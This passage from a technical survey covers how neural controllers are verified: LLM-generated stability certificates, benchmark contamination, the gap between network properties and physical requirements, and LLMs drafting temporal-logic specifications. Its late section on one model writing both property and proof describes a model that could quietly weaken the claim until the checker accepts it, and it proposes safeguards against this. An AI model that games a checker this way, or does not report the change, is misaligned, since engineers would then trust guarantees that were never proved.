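Cao and colleagues arrived at the 63 systems that LLM2Cert verified without feedback by counting the successes in the full run that had needed none, not by doing a separate run. This baseline therefore had access to both SMT solvers and Lean, which is how it can exceed the 57 systems verified with SMT solvers alone.

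The comparison also doesn't show how much results vary between runs, because the 63 are a subset of the 81. A separate run would have produced different proposals and might have solved some systems that the full run missed. The loop-invariant tool LORIS, for example, solved 3.6 percentage points more programs over five runs than in an average run. Differences as small as the one between LLM2Cert's results with only SMT (57) and only Lean (60) could easily be chance.

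### What a success rate predicts

A checked certificate is valid even if the model memorised it from a published paper. But memorised certificates can make the success rate a less reliable predictor of how the method will do on a new system.

BarrierBench's success rate is hard to use in this way because its 100 problems are not independent trials. The framework that Taheri and colleagues built reuses verified certificates as examples, so its chance of success on a problem depends on what the database already contains. An engineer would reasonably use earlier solutions too, but the database may contain nothing useful for a kind of system that nobody has solved, such as a loop with a large trained network.

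The language model may also have seen the systems, or their certificates, during training. Researchers reuse the same examples for years. The equations

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂

appear in a 2015 paper on Lyapunov functions, a 2020 paper on neural barrier certificates, SLyM's literature benchmark and DynaCertBench. Fu and colleagues kept their literature systems out of the data they used for fine-tuning, but this doesn't remove them from what Qwen3.5-2B had read before.

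Some evidence points against simple recall. SLyM's results barely changed when Fu and colleagues reordered and rescaled the variables. For the equations above, the published Lyapunov function has eight terms with coefficients such as 0.45219, while SLyM's is x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². Both work wherever x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.2. A model could still have learned from textbooks that a quadratic of this shape often works for damped oscillators, but that knowledge would also help with new systems.

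DynaCertBench allows a rough comparison between published and new systems. LLM2Cert verified 66 of the 80 systems from the literature (83%), 7 of the 11 that extend published ones (64%) and 8 of the 14 that Cao and colleagues constructed (57%). This decline could mean that the model remembered published solutions, but the 14 constructed systems would be harder anyway, because all have at least five dimensions and none is polynomial. Part of the difficulty also lies in the proofs, since remembering a certificate doesn't help if the solver can't check it. LLM2Cert verified only one of these 14 systems with SMT solvers alone and one with Lean alone.

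### Which systems end up in a benchmark

Cao and colleagues began with 233 entries, 133 from 15 papers and 100 from BarrierBench, and kept 80. They removed:

- 24 exact duplicates;
- 23 entries that repeated the same dynamics with different settings;
- 44 close variants of another system;
- 54 systems that were simpler than they looked, all from BarrierBench;
- 8 that were outside the benchmark's scope.

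Only 32 of BarrierBench's 100 systems remained. Its framework failed to solve ten of the original 100, so its success rate on the remaining 32 could be anywhere from 69% (22 solved), if all ten failures are among them, to 100%, if none are. The true rate seems closer to 69%, because the removed systems were mostly simplified ones and the ten failures had complicated dynamics.

High-dimensional systems were the most likely to be rejected. Of the 29 entries with five or more dimensions, seven were kept, none of them from BarrierBench. In some of the rejected systems, the controller could cancel the nonlinear terms. Others had extra variables that hardly interacted with the rest. The linear BarrierBench system whose certificate was checked by hand earlier has this feature on a smaller scale, since two of its four variables decay to zero on their own.

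Even the remaining systems can be easier than their dimension suggests, so the "Dimensions" column in the first table is a poor guide to difficulty. One system has ten variables, but they form five pairs that are only weakly linked to each other. On the benchmark's domain, where every variable lies between −1 and 1, the sum of the ten squares is a Lyapunov function that falls at a rate of at least 1.8 times its value.

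SLyM's literature benchmark is also selective because all 109 of its systems have a published Lyapunov function, so a perfect method could solve every one. An engineer with a new system doesn't know whether a suitable function exists.

### How many of the controllers are trained networks?

BarrierBench contains no trained controllers, and SLyM's 709 systems have no control input at all.

The closest case among DynaCertBench's 80 literature systems is the pendulum whose original check left out states within 0.4 of the target. Its controller is

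u = 20 tanh(−23.286329θ − 5.27055ω),

where θ is the angle and ω its rate of change. This is a network with a single neuron. The long decimals suggest that a computer chose them, though not necessarily by training. A few other systems come with a fixed linear controller, such as a cart-pole whose controller has four coefficients. A language model can read either kind of formula directly, which isn't true of a network with hundreds of weights.

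A problem can become much easier when the solver is free to design the control input. Six of DynaCertBench's systems come from tests of Fossil 2.0, which can train a controller along with the certificate. Five of the six leave the control input open, so LLM2Cert's language model can write any formula for it. One of these is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, which here has an unlimited input for each of its three variables. A controller can cancel the entire right-hand side and replace it with ẋ = −x, for which the sum of squares is a Lyapunov function. This shortcut is unavailable when the controller is a given trained network.

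Researchers who verify neural controllers use other benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a friendly competition on closed loops with neural networks. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, according to the workshop's list of abstracts, *ARCH26*. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, start from a trained network and compute the states that a loop can reach within a limited time, so they need no proposer. Solving one of these benchmarks is therefore different from finding a certificate that holds for all time, and the number solved can't be compared directly with LLM2Cert's 81 either.

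*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included problem sets on the Lyapunov stability of neural controllers, with six inputs and 275 parameters, and on neural certificates for control systems, with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. These problems test the checker, because the certificate is supplied. Organisers could use them to test models that propose certificates by providing the controller and withholding the certificate.

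### A fair test on neural controllers

A test that compares language models with certificate networks and simpler methods would have to hold several things fixed:

- the trained controllers, whose weights no method may change;
- the dynamics, the initial and unsafe sets, and the smallest region that a certificate must cover;
- the exact proof obligations, including those near the target;
- the checker and its time limit for each obligation;
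- the total budget for each system, counting failed proposals, training and model calls;
- the solved examples that each method may consult.

Contamination is fairly easy to avoid with neural controllers. Retraining the same network from different random weights after the language model's release produces a new controller that can't have been in the model's training data. That data will still have covered the physics of a pendulum, so the test also needs a simple baseline, such as fitting a quadratic template to simulated trajectories. If that baseline does as well as the language model, the model's proposals add little.

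Some of the controllers should have a known certificate that the organisers keep secret. A failure on one of these would show that the proposer or the checker was at fault, whereas a failure on an arbitrary network might only mean that no certificate exists. Each method should also run several times on every controller, with results reported for each run, so that readers can tell a method that succeeded once by luck from one that succeeds every time.

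## Why is it hard to say what a learned controller should satisfy?

A checker proves only the formula it receives, and somebody has to write that formula. Suppose the system in the running example can start anywhere in |x| ≤ 5.5, but an engineer types |x| ≤ 0.55 as the initial set. The invariant |x| ≤ 4 passes every check for the typed problem, yet a system that starts at 5.5 enters the unsafe set after four steps. An engineer can correct this typo in seconds, but finding a formula that captures what people want from the controller is much harder.

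### Requirements about the world and properties of the network

A network verifier checks how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, but people care about what happens in the world. For example, an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used 45 neural networks in place of a huge table of advice. Its engineers wrote nine properties for the networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting benchmark the oldest in the field. One property requires the network to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy this property, but its aircraft would fly almost straight at the other one.

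Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked collision avoidance itself. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so they had to run the networks on only finitely many inputs. They then traced the motion backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether it could have begun at a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favour the system. They still found near-collisions, which also occurred with the original networks without rounding.

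Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, connect the two levels in a smaller example with a neural controller. A car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, s and s′, and outputs a change u in its sideways velocity. The requirement about the world is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The matching property of the network is

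|u + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25.

The number 1.25 is hard to guess from the requirement, but a short calculation explains it. Let p and p′ be the true current and previous positions. If neither the wind nor the controller changed anything, the car would move as far sideways as it did in the last step and arrive at 2p − p′. The network adds u to this, and a change in the wind adds at most 1. Sensor errors can make 2s − s′ differ from 2p − p′ by up to 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre of the road, the distance at which the road ends.

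A program also rescales positions from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1 before the network receives them, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If an engineer gave the verifier the limits in metres and forgot the rescaling, the proof would cover inputs unrelated to the road. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical method to prove that a property of the network's raw numbers implies the requirement in physical units.

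The embedding gap can also cause false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", coded as 1 and 0. Verifiers usually allow every value in between, because listing the possible combinations takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. A verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, a value the real input can never take.

### Controllers that see images

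The car's network receives two numbers with a clear meaning, but dangerous inputs are harder to specify when they are camera images. Two numbers describe the state of an aircraft taxiing along a runway: its distance from the centreline and its heading error. The unsafe set is a range of distances. The controller in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) instead takes a 128-pixel image, and no simple formula describes which combinations of 128 brightness values show an aircraft about to leave the runway.

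Requiring a controller to behave well on every possible image would be too strict, because most combinations of pixels look like noise and no camera will produce them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise definition. A common substitute is to check a small region around each training image, but this leaves out realistic images that don't resemble any training image.

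The 2021 paper uses a generative network, which turns a state and a few extra numbers into an image. Connecting its output to the controller gives a combined network that maps position and heading to a steering command, so an engineer can again describe the unsafe set in metres. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made this first analysis possible. The researchers reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale ones of 8 × 16, and they replaced the generator, itself an imitation of the camera, with a smaller network that imitated the generator.

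*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes it clearer which images a proof covers. The extra numbers in earlier image generators have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell whether a proof for all values between −1 and 1 covers dusk. In the new generator, each extra number is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, with a stated range. The proof allows these quantities to change freely at every step, so it is conservative and covers even implausible flickering.

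On an emergency braking task with an earlier generator, the best previous verifier left 38% of the state space unresolved, while the new procedure resolved all of it. With colour images and the new generator, the procedure resolved more than 80%. A small region of states counts as resolved if the procedure either proved it safe or found a failure in it, so these figures measure how much of the state space the verifier could decide, not how safe the controller is.

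As Akinwande and colleagues say, the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator is faithful. They train it to match simulated camera images and test it on images it hasn't seen. A generator could score well on average and still make an important error, such as leaving out an obstacle of 10 × 10 pixels, which fills about 0.14% of a 200 × 360 image.

### Goals that exist only as rewards or examples

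Designers often train a neural controller without writing down what it must do. They may reward good behaviour or have the network imitate recorded actions, but neither method produces a property to verify. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that neither method generally guarantees the desired behaviour either.

A reward ranks controllers but doesn't define which ones are acceptable. Suppose one controller scores 100 points in 999 of 1,000 runs and crashes in the other, scoring zero, for an average of 99.9. A second controller scores 95 in every run and never crashes. Training favours the first, although a requirement never to crash would rule it out. Designers can raise the penalty for crashing, but however large the penalty, a high average doesn't prove that a controller never crashes.

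Recorded actions can serve as a kind of specification. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) collect images and steering actions from a driving simulator. They train a network to compress each image into a few numbers, then group the compressed images by recorded action. A verifier then checks, for example, whether the controller steers left for every image the network can reconstruct from the "left" group.

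This check shows whether the controller behaves consistently with the recordings. If the recorded driver turned too late, the controller must also turn late to satisfy the specification. The check also covers single decisions, not the closed loop, so it can't show that a sequence of left turns keeps the car on the road.

### Requirements that conflict, leave things out or ask too little

Even written requirements are rarely precise enough for a checker to use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies the speeds, the road conditions and the measurement uncertainty.

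Making requirements precise can reveal that they conflict. In the cruise-control model that Teuber and colleagues verified, a car with a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25 has to brake at a rate of about 22 or more. If a second requirement limits braking to 10 for the passengers' comfort, no action satisfies both. A solver can detect this conflict, but a person has to choose how to resolve it. They could let safety override comfort in an emergency, or they could require a larger gap. With braking limited to 10, a closing speed of 25 requires a gap of 31.25 instead of 3.125, and other drivers may cut into a gap that large.

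*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that tries to handle ambiguous rules and competing goals in traffic. It also describes an existing robotic system for grasping debris in space, for which researchers formalised 20 requirements on matters such as collision avoidance and grip force. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation were beyond the limits of the physical hardware. The case isn't specifically about neural controllers, but the same thing could happen with one.

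A requirement can also be so weak that a useless controller satisfies it. For example, a car that never moves satisfies any requirement that only forbids hitting obstacles. Akinwande and colleagues instead use a *reach-avoid* property, which requires every trajectory to enter a goal set within a fixed time and never touch an unsafe state. This rules out the car that never moves, but a car that jerks and swerves on the way to its destination can still satisfy it, so designers have to state separately anything else they care about.

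### When the model of the system is wrong

A specification also includes the equations for the system, and these may be inaccurate. In the running example, the state grows by a factor of 1.2 per step when the controller does nothing. If the true factor is 1.3, the set |x| ≤ 4 is no longer invariant, because a state of 4 moves to 1.3 × 4 − 1 = 4.2. The state then keeps growing and passes 6 at the sixth step.

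The proof fails, but the system is still safe from its original initial set, |x| ≤ 2. At the edge of a set |x| ≤ c, the next state is 1.3c − 1, which is at most c if c ≤ 3.33, so any c from 2 to 3.33 gives an inductive invariant. Choosing |x| ≤ 3 would have given a valid proof for both systems.

A *robust specification* makes this deliberate by requiring the obligations to hold for a range of systems. For instance, it might require |x| ≤ c to be invariant for every growth factor between 1.2 and 1.3. For any c from 2 to 5, the set |x| ≤ c tolerates factors up to 1 + 1/c, which is 1.25 for c = 4, 1.33 for c = 3 and 1.5 for c = 2, so smaller sets tolerate larger modelling errors. Designers can also train a certificate to tolerate such errors, as Wang and colleagues did with bounded disturbances.

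The theorem about the car in the crosswind is robust in this sense, since it covers every sequence of wind changes and sensor errors within the stated limits. It has no margin for anything larger. With a sensor error of 0.3 instead of 0.25, the same calculation only bounds the next position by 3.15 metres, which is past the edge of the road.

Robustness is a partial answer because it covers only the errors that somebody thought to include. If the sensor in the running example sticks at 0, the controller outputs 0 and a state of 2 passes 6 after seven steps, even if the growth factor is exactly 1.2. A range of growth factors doesn't cover this failure. Adding more kinds of error helps, but it may make the requirement impossible to meet. For example, no controller can keep an unstable system safe forever without any information about its state.

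### Languages for writing specifications

Most network verifiers accept properties in a format called VNN-LIB, which Cordeiro and colleagues criticise for several reasons. A VNN-LIB property can refer to only one network. Users have to negate a property by hand before submitting it, because the format can only express a search for a violating input. Properties can also be so long that a reviewer is unlikely to find a mistake in them. One robustness property of an image classifier takes one line in ordinary mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

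*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) offers a more expressive language for writing properties and translates them into the formats of existing solvers. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it can handle properties of several networks at once and refer directly to a data set.

Daggitt and colleagues built a tool called Vehicle that addresses the embedding gap. For the car, a user writes the limits in metres and defines the rescaling once. From the same text, Vehicle then produces a loss function for training, a query for the network verifier and a statement for a proof assistant. An expert on cars can check the limits without knowing how the network represents them.

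*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to four proof assistants and proves the car theorem in each. In one of them, Rocq, it also proves that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for all time under continuous dynamics. In earlier work with control envelopes, researchers joined the proof about the network to the proof about the physics by hand. Vehicle reduces the risk that the two proofs concern different properties, but a person still has to work out the right property, such as the bound of 1.25.

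Engineers often express requirements about the order of events in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Always |x| < 6" is a safety requirement, and "eventually |x| < 0.1" is a *liveness* requirement, meaning that something good must happen at some point. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a controller can satisfy the liveness requirement no matter how long it takes. Related logics let the user add time limits.

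Some of these logics also score each run by how close it came to a violation. For "always |x| < 6", the score is the smallest value of 6 − |x| along the run, which is 4 for the running example when it starts at 2. A negative score means that the run violated the requirement, so testing tools search for runs with low scores, as Elimelech and colleagues describe.

### Language models that draft requirements

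Writing temporal logic takes training, so researchers have asked language models to translate ordinary sentences into it. Consider the requirement "after every fault, the drone eventually returns to base". A correct translation is

always (fault implies eventually base).

With one bracket in a different place, it becomes

(always fault) implies (eventually base).

The second formula is also valid LTL, but it requires a return to base only if there is a fault at every moment. A drone that has one fault and never comes back satisfies it.

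*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) identifies a central problem, which is that people without training in formal methods struggle to tell whether a formula matches what they meant. The study asks the language model to explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Someone who saw a timeline with one fault, no return to base and the label "satisfied" would probably notice the misplaced bracket. The model's explanation is less reliable, because it may describe the formula the sentence requires instead of the one the model wrote.

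Accuracy on single sentences can overstate how well a model translates a full set of requirements. If a model has a 95% chance of translating each requirement correctly, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of getting all of them right for a system with 20 requirements, such as the one for grasping debris. Researchers also need correct formulas to measure accuracy against, and a new project doesn't have them.

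In their October 2026 research agenda, which grew out of a seminar on systems with learned components, Zheng and colleagues describe the wider problem as a *specification bottleneck*: proofs, tests and runtime monitors all need precise requirements, but the information needed to write them is scattered across regulations, accident reports, operating procedures and experts' unstated expectations. They suggest using *foundation models*, large general-purpose models such as language models, to turn this material into candidate requirements. Other tools would check that the candidates are consistent and physically possible, and people would review them.

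The agenda cites two existing tools that work this way for testing automated driving. TARGET turns traffic rules into a structured description and then into test scenarios, while SAFE reconstructs crashes from written reports and road sketches. For the longer term, Zheng and colleagues propose a "living" specification in which every requirement stays linked to its source, its tests, its proofs and its monitors. If a regulation changes, engineers could see which proofs no longer apply.

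The agenda reports no experiments on whether this would work, and it leaves open how to detect and resolve conflicting requirements. It recommends starting with tasks where an independent tool can decide whether the model's output is correct. Proposing invariants is such a task. Drafting requirements only partly qualifies, because a tool can find contradictions between formulas but can't determine what people want.

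### Should the same model write the property and the proof?

If one language model drafts the property, proposes the certificate and revises both until the checker accepts them, it can succeed by weakening the property until it is easy to prove. Using one model would still be convenient, because a failed proof can reveal a missing assumption, and the same model may be well placed to correct the property.

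Suppose the task is to prove that the running example is safe from every start in |x| ≤ 5.5. The claim is false, so no certificate exists. A model that can edit the property still has at least two ways to get a proof. It can shrink the initial set to |x| ≤ 5, which is an inductive invariant, or it can require safety for only three steps, since a trajectory starting at 5.5 doesn't pass 6 until the fourth. In both cases the checker correctly reports that the edited property holds.

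The smaller initial set might be what the engineer needs to know about, so it matters whether the model reports the change. Language models sometimes weaken their claims. In one of the loop-invariant tasks, GPT-4.1 switched to an invariant that was too weak to prove the property. The property was fixed in that task, so the attempt failed.

Zheng and colleagues describe work on conventional software in which a model's proposed specifications are repeatedly checked and revised until one can be verified. This is a reasonable way to document software that is already known to be correct. With an untested neural controller, the same procedure could accurately describe the controller's faults and present them as requirements.

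Several safeguards can help, and each has its own blind spot.

- **A frozen theorem.** A program or a person fixes the statement before the proof begins, as in LLM2Cert. This prevents both changes in the example, as long as the frozen part includes the dynamics and the initial set. It doesn't help if the statement was wrong from the start.
- **Vacuity checks.** A solver tests whether an implication is true only because its condition never occurs. This would expose the formula with the misplaced bracket if no run of the system has a fault at every moment. It wouldn't expose the three-step property, which makes a real claim about every start in |x| ≤ 5.5.
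- **Known bad behaviour.** Engineers check that the specification rejects runs that they know to be unacceptable. The run 5.5, 5.6, 5.72, 5.864, 6.04 ends in the unsafe set, but both weakened properties allow it, so this test exposes both. It can't reveal that the specification also allows a failure nobody has seen or imagined.
- **Independent review.** Someone who didn't write the property compares it with the original requirement. This can catch any kind of mistake in principle, but the reviewer has to understand the formula. If the reviewer is another language model, it may misread the requirement in the same way as the first.

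The safeguards work better together. For example, a team could test and review the property, then freeze it, and send any later change back to the reviewer.

### Are partial properties worth proving?

Nobody can write a complete specification of good driving, so any proof about a neural controller for a car will cover only part of what people want. Zheng and colleagues argue for proving selected properties anyway, as long as engineers can state these properties precisely and the properties clearly affect the safety of the whole system. The car theorem meets this standard. It rules out one serious kind of accident as long as its assumptions hold, though it does not cover comfort or speed.

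People may take "verified" to mean "safe". The property that required ACAS Xu to advise a turn sounds like collision avoidance, so someone who heard that a network satisfies it could easily conclude that the network avoids collisions. In another example, from Zheng and colleagues, a perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a scene, and a planner can reason correctly from that description and still drive into the pedestrian.

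Whether to trust a partial property depends largely on the argument connecting it to the system. The bound of 1.25 comes with a proof that any controller satisfying it keeps the car on the road. The ACAS Xu property has no such proof, so it is more useful as a test than as a guarantee. A violation reveals a fault worth fixing, but a network may satisfy the property and still cause a collision.

Even a sound argument depends on its assumptions, such as the limit of 0.25 on the sensor error. Zheng and colleagues suggest monitoring assumptions during operation and handing control to a simpler, verified controller when one fails. To monitor the sensor error, the car would need a second source of information about its position, because the error can't be determined from that sensor's readings alone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some properties depend on physical quantities the system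 cannot observe, so a monitor can't check those properties.
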